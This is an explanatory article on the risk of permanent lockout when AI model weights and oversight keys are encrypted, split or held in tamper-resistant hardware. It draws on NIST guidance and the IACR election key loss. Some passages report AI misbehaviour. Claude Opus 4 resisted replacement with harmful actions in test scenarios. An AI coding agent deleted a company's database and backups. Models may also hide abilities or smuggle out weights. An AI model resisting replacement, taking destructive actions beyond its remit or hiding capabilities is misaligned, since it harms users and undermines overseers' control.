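# Permanent Loss of Access When Securing AI Model Weights and Oversight Keys

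## How a security measure can permanently destroy access

Irrecoverable lockout occurs when no legitimate party can regain access to data or a system by any available means, even though nothing has been stolen. This risk has existed for as long as strong encryption. A company can lose the key to its encrypted records, or an investor can die and leave a cryptocurrency wallet that the heirs cannot open. AI developers now face the same risk with their models and the keys that control them.

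Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. An oversight key is a secret needed to authorise, inspect, update or stop an AI system or the chips it runs on. Anyone who steals one can give orders in the owner's name.

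Model weights and oversight keys are both worth stealing, so developers have reason to encrypt the weights, split important keys between several people and keep secrets inside tamper-resistant hardware. These measures shut out everyone who lacks the right credential, including an owner who has lost it.

### Secrecy against availability

Security engineers usually divide their aims into three. Confidentiality means unauthorised people do not learn the information. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means the people entitled to it can access it when they need it.

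The first and the third conflict. Barker and Barker (2025) explain in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, that an organisation generally needs another copy of a key to recover from losing it, but each further copy gives intruders another place to break into and adds another custodian who could be bribed or deceived. They write that "key confidentiality requirements conflict with continuity of operations requirements". They also cite guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget, which warned federal agencies that encrypting their data puts its availability at risk.

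Cryptography is also unusually bad at coping with faults. In the lecture slides *Availability and Security*, Gutmann compares it with car and aircraft engineering. If a sensor in a car fails, the software can substitute the last good reading so that the driver can get home. Cryptographic software reports an error and stops if it finds a single wrong bit. Gutmann knows of no standard for how to continue after such an error.

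A 256-bit key with even one wrong bit cannot decrypt any of a file. If the owner knows that only a bit or two are wrong, a computer can find them by trying the alternatives. But if half the key is missing, there are 2<sup>128</sup> alternatives, which is far too many to try.

### One weight file, three layers

Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, which makes a two-terabyte file. The owner's software generates a random 256-bit (32-byte) data key, encrypts the file with it and deletes the readable original. The data key is now as sensitive as the file was, so the software encrypts it too, with a second key called a key-encryption key, and stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file.

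The extra layer saves work because changing the key-encryption key requires the owner to re-encrypt only 32 bytes, not the two terabytes. One key-encryption key can also cover the data keys of a thousand files, so staff have only one secret to guard closely. But if they lose it, they lose all the data keys and files it protects.

The key-encryption key is stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device. The security blog Educated Guesswork describes the ideal HSM as one that can encrypt and decrypt without ever exposing its keys. Some HSMs also deliberately erase their own keys, a process called zeroization, when their sensors detect tampering. IBM's 4769, for example, destroys its critical keys and becomes permanently inoperable when it detects signs of a possible attack. Its owner must keep it within set ranges of temperature, humidity and air pressure at all times.

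When a server needs the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the HSM. The HSM checks that the request is permitted, decrypts the data key and sends it back, and the server uses it to decrypt the weights into memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe stricter arrangements that use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the operating system cannot read. In one, a key service allows decryption only after the sealed area supplies signed proof that it is running the approved code. In another, the sealed area generates the key itself. The white paper adds that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to close off the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot access them directly.

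If the HSM fails and nobody has a copy of the key-encryption key, the two-terabyte file and the encrypted data key beside it are still intact on disk, but neither can be decrypted. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Extra copies of the encrypted file do not help, because every copy needs the same lost key.

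The only way to recover the weights is to copy them from a server that still has them in memory, where they are in readable form. An engineer who realises this quickly enough can save them again under a new key, but restarting the server to fix the problem erases them from its memory. Recovery may never have been possible if the server runs the weights inside a trusted execution environment, which is designed to stop anyone copying them from a running machine.

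### Destroying data by destroying a key

Organisations also destroy access to data on purpose. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to data on a storage medium infeasible for a given level of effort. Organisations can overwrite or shred the disk, or they can use cryptographic erase, which destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. When NIST (2025) announced the final version that September, it called cryptographic erase common across all encrypted media and pointed to new guidance on which keys to destroy, how to zeroize them and when the method may be acceptable for keys that someone else manages.

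An owner who loses the last copy of a key-encryption key has therefore accidentally carried out a recognised deletion procedure. A forgotten copy in a drawer or on an old backup tape could restore access, so the owner hopes to find exactly the kind of copy that someone deliberately erasing data worries about.

### Why there is nobody to appeal to

A customer who forgets a bank password can prove their identity at a branch and get a new one. This works because the bank keeps its own record of the balance, which its staff can read without the password. Encrypted model weights are different because the decryption key is an input to the calculation that turns the stored file back into weights. A court order or a valid passport cannot replace a lost key. The manufacturer of the hardware security module (HSM) that held the key cannot supply it either, if the device worked as advertised and nobody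 exported a copy.

An outside company can help only if it kept a copy of what was lost. Marcel Bucher, a professor at the University of Cologne, switched off the data-consent option in ChatGPT and lost two years of grant applications and teaching materials, according to the OECD's *Professor Loses Two Years of Academic Work After ChatGPT Data Deletion* (2026). In Bucher's account, which Belshaw quotes in *Privacy by design means what it says on the tin*, OpenAI cited "privacy by design" and said it had no backup of the chats. The cause was OpenAI's policy of keeping nothing, rather than encryption, and OpenAI could have chosen a different policy. But Bucher was left in the same position as someone who has lost an encryption key, because OpenAI could not restore his work even if it was willing to help.

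### Outages that end and lockouts that do not

In the first hours, a temporary outage and a permanent lockout can look alike, because in both cases the people in charge cannot get in and the usual procedure fails. Access can be restored only if a working copy of the key or of the readable data still exists and someone can reach it.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer et al., 2020) opens with a temporary outage of this sort at Google in September 2012. The company announced a new WiFi password for its commuter buses, and the rush of employees looking it up overwhelmed an internal password manager. The engineer on call had no experience with the service, which had not failed in five years. Restarting it required an HSM smart card. The cards were in safes, and the combination of the safe in Australia was stored in the password manager itself. Engineers there eventually opened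 the safe with a power drill. Meanwhile, a colleague in California who had memorised the combination of the safe there had fetched another card, which did not seem to work either until someone turned it over. Google could restore access because the keys had existed throughout.

A lucky recovery can also come from an outside party. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS with a single nine-second command, as PC Gamer reported in *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*. The founder and his customers did emergency work by hand for several days before Railway, the cloud provider, recovered a recent backup. If the only surviving backup had been encrypted and its key had been deleted with the database, Railway could not have recovered any usable data.

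### The routes to lockout

Barker and Barker list the failures for which an organisation should plan, and most of them are humdrum: lost key cards, forgotten passwords, broken card readers, a power cut after which equipment needs setting up again, records that no longer show which key belongs to whom. Any of these causes an outage. It becomes a lockout when nothing stands behind the thing that failed. The main routes are these:

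- Someone loses or corrupts the only copy of a key.
- Too few key shares survive. A threshold scheme splits a key into *n* shares, any *t* of which suffice to use it, so the loss of *n* − *t* + 1 shares locks out everyone, including the holders who still have theirs. An international association of cryptographers could not count the votes in its own 2025 election because one trustee had lost a share.
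- Hardware breaks or erases itself, and the keys inside go with it.
- A migration fails. Staff move to a new HSM or new software, wipe the old one, and only then find that the new one cannot read some of the keys.
- A holder refuses to cooperate, or dies without passing the secret on.
- The recovery route depends on the system that has failed, like the safe whose combination was in the password manager.

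These routes overlap in practice. In *Care and Feeding of HSMs*, a conference talk, Pelis (2025), a security engineer at the camera company Verkada, described a group of key holders who locked themselves out through a typing mistake and lost all the keys. The key holders were present and willing, but the rule that protected the keys from them caused the loss. Pelis also described a smart card that somebody had overwritten months before anyone needed it. Practitioners worry most about this sort of loss because the mistake locks them out immediately, but nobody finds out until an emergency.

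### Losing weights and losing an oversight key

If a laboratory loses a model's weights, the model becomes unavailable once the last running copy shuts down. The laboratory then has to do without it or train it again. Retraining takes time and money and, because training involves chance, generally produces different weights. The new model may be just as capable, but safety tests on the old one do not automatically hold for it. However, losing the weights does not leave a model running that nobody can control.

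An owner who loses an oversight key still has the system but no longer has authority over it. Most of these keys work by signature. The system contains a public key as its trust anchor, which it accepts as authoritative without further proof, and it carries out only commands signed with the matching private key. If the private key is lost, nobody can produce a valid signature.

What happens next depends on whether the designers built the system to fail open or fail closed. A fail-open system keeps running when it cannot complete its authorisation check, even though its owner can no longer update it or stop it by command, while a fail-closed system stops. This matters most for chips that need a regular usage licence, a signed message that permits a limited amount of use. With nobody able to renew their licences, these chips would stop one after another as the licences ran out.

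Losing the stop key to a fail-open system is less frightening than it sounds, because the data centre's owner can still cut the power. But cutting the power doesn't let anyone inspect or correct the system, and it isn't an option when the hardware is in somebody else's building. It also can't help with a fail-closed system, which has already stopped because the key was lost.

The usual precautions for one kind of key can also be wrong for the other. Barker and Barker recommend keeping backup or archive copies of keys that decrypt stored data, including key-encryption keys, until nobody needs the data. They rule out archiving private signing keys and discourage even backing them up in most cases, because a second copy casts doubt on who signed. They suggest generating a spare key pair in advance and distributing its public half, so that the spare can take over if the first key becomes unavailable.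 This works well as long as the systems in the field already accept the spare. If the hardware has a single, permanently fixed trust anchor and the owner loses the private key, the chips will reject any new key the owner generates.

### The public record

There appears to be no public case of an AI laboratory losing its weights because it lost a key. This is only mildly reassuring, since a laboratory would have little reason to announce such a loss.

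The nearest case is a deletion in Beijing. A technology company had moved the data of its AI short-drama department to new servers and told the staff they were no longer allowed to use the old ones. On 3 September 2024 an engineer in that department, surnamed Wang, logged in to the old servers with an account that still worked, entered a command to delete everything in a folder belonging to the AI games department, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it, as the technology news site IT之家 reported in *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). It affected about 89 terabytes, including models the company had developed and their training data. Wang called it a mistake, but prosecutors used messages on his phone to show that he was clearing computing capacity for private jobs, and he received five years and ten months in prison.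 According to 北京新闻 in *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026), the compensation of about 204,000 yuan covered the labour and computing power needed to repair the data, which suggests that the company recovered at least part of it.

The case is evidence that a developer can lose working access to its own models without any thief or outside attacker. It offers little evidence about keys, which if anything could be lost faster. Deleting the 89 terabytes took most of a day, which gave someone time to notice and step in, whereas destroying the key-encryption key protecting them would have taken a moment.

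Evidence on keys themselves has to come from fields that have depended on them for longer, such as key escrow, electronic voting, cryptocurrency custody and the management of the internet's root key. The comparison is fair for the devices and for the people, who forget passwords and leave jobs in every industry, but weaker for the assets. A cryptocurrency owner can back up a whole fortune on a sheet of paper, whereas a laboratory needs both a small key and an enormous file to survive.

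## Deciding whether theft or loss would be worse for each asset

A laboratory cannot protect a key that its staff have forgotten about. Barker and Barker therefore require organisations to keep an inventory of every long-term key, with its owner, type, purpose and expiry date. The inventory identifies each key but does not contain the key itself, unless it also serves as the backup. They attribute significant outages to staff installing certificates, the signed records that tie a public key to its owner, without noting what used them.

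Model weights belong in the same inventory. A model's entry has to cover its architecture and the code that runs it as well as the weight file, because the weights are useless without them. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, treats the architecture and code as part of what a developer must keep.

Each entry then needs a recovery rule that specifies what copies exist, who may use them and who must approve. The rule can be to keep no copy and accept the loss, as long as somebody chose it. The laboratory can decide most cases by asking how much harm a theft would do, how much harm a permanent loss would do, and whether it could remake or replace the asset.

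### What one more copy is worth

One more copy of an asset raises the yearly chance of theft by some amount *a* and lowers the yearly chance of permanent loss by some amount *b*. If a theft would do harm *T* and a permanent loss would do harm *L*, the copy is worth making if *b* × *L* is greater than *a* × *T*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the owner has a 2% chance of losing any one copy of a key in a given year, the copies fail independently, and each extra copy adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of theft. A second copy cuts the chance of losing every copy from 2% to 0.04%, so it is worth having unless theft would be more than about ten times as bad as loss. A third copy cuts that chance to 0.0008%, so it is worth having only if loss would be more than about five times as bad as theft.

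Real copies are less independent than this calculation assumes. One fire, software bug or forgotten password can make two copies unusable at once, so a second copy in the same building protects less against loss than calculated. A laboratory also can't estimate *T* or *L* reliably, but it can usually tell whether one is ten times the other, which is roughly the precision it needs to decide whether to keep a second copy.

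### Weights in use and retired weights

For a leading model, theft of the weights is usually worse than loss. Theft is permanent because the owner has no way to revoke a stolen copy. If the owner loses the weights of a model in use, customers lose the service and the laboratory has to train a replacement. That is expensive, but the cost is limited to the training bill plus the business lost in the meantime.

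Accidental loss is also less likely while a model is in use. Many servers hold its weights in memory, and if one fails to decrypt the file, someone notices the same day.

For retired weights, loss is likely to be worse than theft. No server is running them, so only the encrypted file and its key remain, and the key could disappear years before anyone tries to use it. Theft matters less as newer models overtake the old one. Retraining is a poor remedy for loss because the people who want a retired model back, such as researchers comparing it with its successors, want that particular model.

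The file is cheap to store, but it is harder to keep the key for as long as the file. *Model weight preservation* reports that three chatbots each estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but archival cloud storage costs about a dollar per terabyte per month, or about $24 a year for a two-terabyte file.

### Keys that open, sign, record and authorise

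**Decryption keys.** A decryption key is as valuable as the data it decrypts. A thief who takes the key still needs the encrypted file, but an owner who loses the key immediately loses access to the data. Barker and Barker therefore require US government key-recovery systems to keep recovery information as durable and available as the data it protects.

Assets with different recovery rules need different key-encryption keys. Suppose one key covers both the retired models, which a laboratory has promised to keep, and a dangerous model, which it may one day want to destroy. Every backup of the key made for the retired models is then another way to get into the dangerous one. The laboratory also can't erase the dangerous model by destroying the key without losing the retired models. Separating the assets later is easy, but the laboratory must also destroy any old backups of the shared key.

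**Code-signing keys.** Servers use a code signature to check that a program came from the laboratory. Someone who steals the signing key can get a malicious program accepted by the machines that hold the weights, and so may be able to steal the model. If the laboratory loses the key, existing software keeps running, but nobody can issue new versions, including security fixes. The loss can also block an emergency recovery, because servers that run only signed code won't start a newly written tool for rescuing the weights from memory unless it is signed.

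**Keys to audit logs.** Audit logs record what people and AI systems did, and they are often encrypted. A thief who has the decryption key can read private conversations. If the laboratory loses the key, investigators cannot use the logs to find out what happened in an incident. Whoever caused the incident might benefit from that loss, which is a good reason to keep the backup key away from the people and systems that the logs cover.

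The other kind of key lets auditors detect changes to the logs. If the laboratory uses a symmetric authentication key, the same secret both creates and checks the seal, so anyone who steals it can forge entries. Digital signatures are easier to manage because the key for checking them is public. Auditors can keep as many copies of it as they like, and they can still verify old entries if the laboratory loses the private key.

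A thief with the key that signs chips' usage licences could keep running chips that their overseers meant to stop. Losing the key would also be severe if the chips shut down without a valid licence, and the harm would then depend almost entirely on whether they already accept a second key.

### NIST's advice by type of key

Barker and Barker distinguish a backup, which is a copy of a key still in service, from an archive, which holds keys after their working life has ended. For the keys a laboratory is most likely to worry about, their draft Revision 6 gives this advice:

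| Key | Back it up while in service? | Archive it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Data key for stored files | Yes | Yes, until nobody needs the data |
| Key-encryption key | Yes | Yes, until nobody needs the keys beneath it |
| Symmetric key that seals logs | Yes, if people must check stored logs | Yes, for as long as they must |
| Private signing key | Generally no, with exceptions | No |
| Private authorisation key | Yes, unless the owner can replace it quickly | No |

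They add that if the storage system does not protect the key at the top of such a hierarchy, that key should stay offline, for example in a safe that takes two people to open.

*What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, by the security company Encryption Consulting, advises organisations to keep following Revision 5, from 2020, until NIST finishes the new version. The choice makes little difference for the keys in the table, because Barker and Barker's draft keeps Revision 5's basic answers on what an organisation may back up or archive. However, the draft separates keys that protect stored keys from those that protect keys in transit, which makes it easier to see which ones need long-term copies.

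Three smaller changes matter more than they look:

- Revision 5 ruled out backing up the random seed used in generating keys. The draft allows it when the seed can regenerate a key, as some new quantum-resistant algorithms permit. Anyone who has such a seed has the key, so the inventory must list it as one.
- The draft's backup table allows copies of the private half of an ephemeral key-agreement key, which a machine uses once to set up a shared secret. Revision 5 said no, and the draft's own appendix still forbids it. The table entry looks like a mistake, and the appendix is the safer guide.
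- The draft warns about backups of stateful hash-based signing keys, a quantum-resistant type suited to signing firmware. Such a key is a stock of one-time keys with a record of which ones the owner has used. Restoring last month's backup also restores last month's record, so the owner may use a one-time key twice, and that can let an attacker forge signatures.

### Why a decryption key needs a backup and a signing key may not

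A new key can protect new files, but it cannot decrypt files encrypted under the lost key. The owner can recover those files only from a copy of the lost key or of the unencrypted data, made before the loss.

Losing a signing key only prevents the owner from making new signatures. Existing signatures stay valid because anyone can check them with the public key. A replacement key can sign as soon as the machines that check signatures accept it, so a spare key pair can take the place of a backup if its public half is already installed as a second trust anchor.

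Barker and Barker tell owners to decide whether to back up a signing key by comparing the time needed to recover the old key with the time needed to generate a new pair and distribute its public half. A company that signs software for its own servers might replace its key in an afternoon. A certificate authority might need far longer because its public key is built into other people's browsers and operating systems. Barker and Barker accept a backup in that case. They also say an owner who recovers a signing key from backup should use it only for the immediate need and then replace it.

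The deciding question for a licence-signing key is whether a replacement would arrive in time. It doesn't matter much whether an organisation classifies the key as "signing" or "authorisation" in NIST's scheme. A chip with a single trust anchor fixed in its hardware is an extreme case, because the matching private key can never be replaced. The holder then has little choice but to back up the key and accept the extra risk of theft.

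### The control that requires a way back

Control SC-12(1) in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires organisations to keep information on some systems available even if users lose their cryptographic keys. NIST gives a forgotten passphrase as an example of key loss. It describes key escrow, which means leaving a key or the means to recover it with another party, as a common solution.

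The control is only in NIST's high baseline, which covers systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. A laboratory that classes its weight storage as moderate could therefore pass an audit with only one copy of the key.

SC-12(1) also covers only information, so a laboratory can satisfy it by keeping a second copy of the weights under a different key. An owner who loses the private key that authorises chips can still read every file but can no longer authorise the chips. The control does not cover that loss, so oversight keys need a separate rule.

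### What AI security guidance asks for

Early guidance concentrated on theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND Corporation urged developers to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Both steps reduce the opportunities for theft, but on their own they also leave fewer copies to recover from and fewer people who can restore access. The advice allows for a backup, since a limited number of systems can be two or three, but a team told only to reduce copies might well keep only one.

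RAND also defined five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and expect to revise it significantly.

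The draft names availability as an objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. Accidents are not the only reason. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a hostile state may want to prevent a rival from having an advanced model as well as to acquire one. Destroying the last copy of a key would deprive the rival of access, and it might be easier than smuggling out terabytes of weights.

Two of the draft's requirements affect the risk of lockout. It calls for AI chips with secure key storage built into the hardware, which keeps intruders from reaching the keys but also makes them harder for the owner to copy. It also requires dual authorisation, meaning two authorised people must approve an action, with emphasis on operations involving the protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest clearance, so nobody can approve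 the operation if all these custodians are unavailable.

The draft allows a laboratory to enforce dual authorisation through an approval workflow or by splitting a secret between the two people. If an approver disappears, an administrator may be able to repair the workflow. But if each person holds half of a secret and nobody has a copy, the secret can't be recovered once either half is lost. In commentary that the draft reproduces, NIST also warns organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation when safety demands an immediate response, which could include a command to stop an AI system.

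The draft takes controls from ten of SP 800-53's twenty families. It omits contingency planning, the family that covers backups and recovery, which would be a serious omission in a complete standard. Thiergart and colleagues call the draft a partial overlay, a set of additions to existing controls, and limit it to measures that organisations must start years ahead. They say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so the draft is not meant to be used alone. The complete version is to build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates the government's high baseline for cloud services, and those baselines cover recovery.

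Some recovery measures still meet the draft's test for inclusion. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers cannot influence a chip's design afterward. A second trust anchor in the hardware is one such feature, and if the laboratory does not ask for it during the design phase, it cannot be added to chips already built.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

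Security guidance for model weights focuses mainly on preventing theft. Anthropic, however, has publicly committed to preserving weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep those of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a low-cost first step.

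Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even after a better one arrives. Researchers can still learn from old models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and took harmful actions when it had no other way to avoid replacement, so the company hopes that retiring models more gently will give them less reason to resist. The fourth and most speculative reason is that the models themselves might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

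Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has since added an exception to the promise, allowing deletion in "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement. It also says the company will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it closes. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paying subscribers can still use it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but the company has not promised this for other models.

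In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise as formalizing what he assumed the company already did. *Model weight preservation* also approves of the promise as a precedent but doubts that it directly benefits the models. The essay compares stored weights to a dead person's DNA. Using the DNA to create a happy new person would not bring back the dead person, and keeping the weights may likewise do nothing for whatever in a running model might have had interests. A model that reasoned this way would not be reassured by the promise.

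For whoever runs the storage, the company's public promise to keep retired weights matters more than the philosophical dispute. The promise does not mention keys, but keeping encrypted weights without their key would meet its wording while leaving the weights unusable.

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a comparable promise. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT on all plans, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, but withdrawing a model from an app does not show that anyone deleted its weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to the weights of retired models. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's forum, a Dutch developer asked for the Gemini 2.5 weights under a research licence. Publishing a model's weights would nearly eliminate the risk of loss, since thousands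 of people would have copies. But the company could never take the weights back, so publication suits only models that are safe for anyone to have.

### Whether to let a dangerous model disappear

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. Safety tests can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model may hide them, and people have kept discovering new abilities in models months after release. If a deployed model turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, the company must be able to shut it down quickly. Keeping the weights afterwards may be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out.

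*Model weight preservation* calls this fairly compelling and adds that a promise with safety exceptions is more believable than an absolute one. The constitution comes closer to such a promise by making an exception for extreme cases, although legal deletion is the only example it gives.

The earlier calculation supports Haggstrom up to a point. If a theft could kill many people and a loss would only deprive researchers of a model to study, *T* is far more than ten times *L*, so even a second copy is hard to justify. The laboratory can reasonably accept a high risk of losing such a model by accident.

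Accidentally losing a key does not necessarily make anyone safer, because the laboratory does not know that every copy is gone. It may stop guarding the encrypted file, thinking nobody can open it, and a forgotten copy of the key may then turn up. The loss therefore deprives the owner of the model without ensuring that nobody else can use it. An owner who wants the model gone has to trace and erase every copy of the key and of the readable weights, and record who did it.

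The laboratory also has reasons not to rush to delete the weights. If a thief already has a copy, deleting the original won't stop the thief, and it removes the laboratory's best means of testing defences. The training method also usually survives the deletion. Thiergart and colleagues list research and software among the assets to protect because an adversary could use them to build a comparable model. If the method is poorly guarded, the cost of training is a real obstacle to an attacker, but not a permanent one.

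A reader commenting on Haggstrom's post suggested a compromise in which the weights are kept offline in a maximum-security facility where safety researchers can study them, perhaps with a set date for permanent deletion. This seems the better default if the laboratory has a facility it trusts to keep out the attackers it expects. If it doesn't, the laboratory should delete the weights, as Haggstrom argues. In both cases it should keep the logs and test results, because they are the remaining evidence of what the model could do and how the laboratory missed it.

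### Five assets and their rules

The table applies the three questions to a hypothetical laboratory that uses its own keys to sign code and license chips, and that has promised to keep its retired models.

| Asset | If stolen | If lost | Can the laboratory remake or replace it? | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired weights and their key-encryption key | Moderate harm, falling as newer models appear | A broken promise and the end of research on that model | No. Retraining gives different weights | Keep a second copy of both file and key at another site for as long as the promise lasts |
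| Weights judged too dangerous to release | Possibly catastrophic | The end of research on the model | Roughly, if the training method survives | Keep one offline copy under its own key, accept accidental loss, and set a date to renew or destroy it |
| Code-signing key | Malicious code can reach the weights | No new software until a replacement works | Yes, if servers already trust a spare | Make no copy. Keep a spare key pair elsewhere and install its public half now |
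| Key that decrypts audit logs | Exposure of private records | Investigators cannot read the evidence | No, for logs already written | Keep a backup outside the control of anyone the logs cover, for as long as the logs matter |
| Key that licenses chips | Unauthorised chips can keep running | Fail-closed chips stop as their licences expire | Only if the chips already accept a second key | Require a second trust anchor before buying. For chips with only one, back up the private key under the strictest control |

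## Choosing how many people hold a key and how many must agree

Copying a whole key makes it harder to lose but easier to steal. A threshold scheme eases this trade-off by splitting the key into *n* shares, any *t* of which are enough to use it. The owner keeps access after losing up to *n* − *t* shares, and a thief needs at least *t* shares to use the key. But a bad choice of *n* and *t* can make a split key easier to lose than an unsplit one.

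### Splitting a secret with a straight line

The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that you need at least two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Each of three holders receives the height of the line at one point:

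- Holder 1 gets *f*(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets *f*(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets *f*(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

Holders 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting their shares: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from holder 1's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from holder 2's point give 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 again. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they find the slope by halving the difference between their shares, which is −5, or 6 modulo 11. Half of 6 is 3.

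Holder 1 alone can learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits the share with a different slope (10 for a secret of 0, 9 for a secret of 1, and so on), and all eleven are equally likely.

To require three holders, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general, a threshold of *t* needs a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. Real systems use a modulus of about 256 bits or more, and each share is about as long as the key. A laboratory can therefore split the key to a two-terabyte weight file into five short shares without splitting the file.

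### Rebuilding the key or using it in pieces

The simplest way to use the shares is to enter them into one machine, which rebuilds the key. An intruder who controls that machine can copy the rebuilt key and use it later without the holders. Threshold decryption removes this risk. Each holder's device does part of the decryption with its own share and releases only the partial result, so the whole key never exists in one place.

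The same small numbers can show how this works with ElGamal, the public-key method that most electronic voting systems use. The calculation is modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents still follow arithmetic modulo 11. The private key is 7 and the public key is 2<sup>7</sup> = 13. To encrypt the message 3, a sender:

1. picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 2<sup>5</sup> = 9;
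2. calculates 13<sup>5</sup> = 4 and multiplies the message by it to get 12;
3. sends the pair (9, 12).

Anyone with the private key, 7, can calculate 9<sup>7</sup> = 4, divide 12 by 4 and read the message. Holders 1 and 2 can get the same 4 without anyone calculating the private key. Holder 1 raises 9 to the power of their share, 10, and gets 18. Holder 2 raises 9 to the power of their share, 2, and gets 12. In the earlier example, twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share gives the secret (20 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11). With exponents, doubling becomes squaring and subtracting becomes dividing, so they calculate 18<sup>2</sup> ÷ 12 = 4.

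In an AI laboratory, the message would be the data key for one model. The server that receives it can open that model's file, but the key-encryption key, which also covers the other models, stays split into shares. Threshold decryption requires more complicated software and a public-key method in place of the simpler symmetric cipher that usually encrypts data keys. It protects against lockout no better than rebuilding the key does, because both fail if fewer than *t* shares survive.

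Some HSMs hold a whole key but use it only after several people insert smart cards, which is easy to mistake for splitting the key among those people. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the people who hold election keys, says Estonia's early internet voting system worked this way. One HSM held the single decryption key and decrypted the ballots once enough officials had inserted their tokens. If an HSM like this breaks and nobody has a backup, the officials cannot count the votes, even if all of them have working tokens. A designer who hears that a key "needs three of five people" should ask whether the five hold shares of the key or only permission to use the device that contains it.

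### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the main professional body for academic cryptographers. It elects its leaders with Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each vote in the voter's browser. In 2022 it used Helios without trouble to fill seven posts, with 645 votes cast (IACR, 2022).

The same seven posts, four officers and three directors, were up for election again in 2025. The IACR chose Rodríguez-Henríquez, Yung and Fiore for that year's election committee (IACR, 2025), and under the association's bylaws its three members also served as trustees of the election key. According to the minutes, the board heard in October that preparations were going as planned (IACR, 2025). Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

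In Helios, each trustee generates a separate key pair, and the system multiplies the public keys together to make one public key for the election. The matching private key is the sum of the trustees' private keys, but nobody adds them up. Each trustee contributes a partial decryption, as in the example above, but Helios needs one from every trustee.

After the vote closed, two trustees uploaded their contributions. The third, Moti Yung, a researcher at Google, had lost his private key. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the result, in a statement that Gutmann (2025) passed on to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. Anyone could see whose key was missing on the public election page, as heise online's *WTF* pointed out. The missing key would not have stopped people from voting,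 because a browser needs only the public key to encrypt a ballot.

The association declared the election void and started a new one on 21 November, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Turner reported that the association also adopted a two-of-three threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. The second vote ended on 20 December, and IACR now lists four officers and three directors with terms from 2026 to 2028.

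The lost key therefore delayed the association by about five weeks and caused it some embarrassment. The harm was limited because the voters still knew how they wanted to vote and could be asked again. A laboratory that loses the key to a retired model has no equivalent remedy.

### Why the association had required all three

The association required all three trustees to take part so that no two could collude to read individual votes or work out the result. As heise online remarked, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out.

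The all-trustee design is also simple. Benaloh and colleagues note that its key generation fits in about a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable trustee can check on the spot. Generating a threshold key without a central dealer takes several rounds of secret messages between trustees and far more code, and it is easier to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published threshold protocol for elections was insecure when most trustees were dishonest. In a three-trustee example, two dishonest trustees could choose the election's key so that one of them knew the entire private key, and the honest trustee's checks would still pass. Requiring trustees to prove that they know their own secrets fixes this. A laboratory should therefore use an established implementation rather than write its own.

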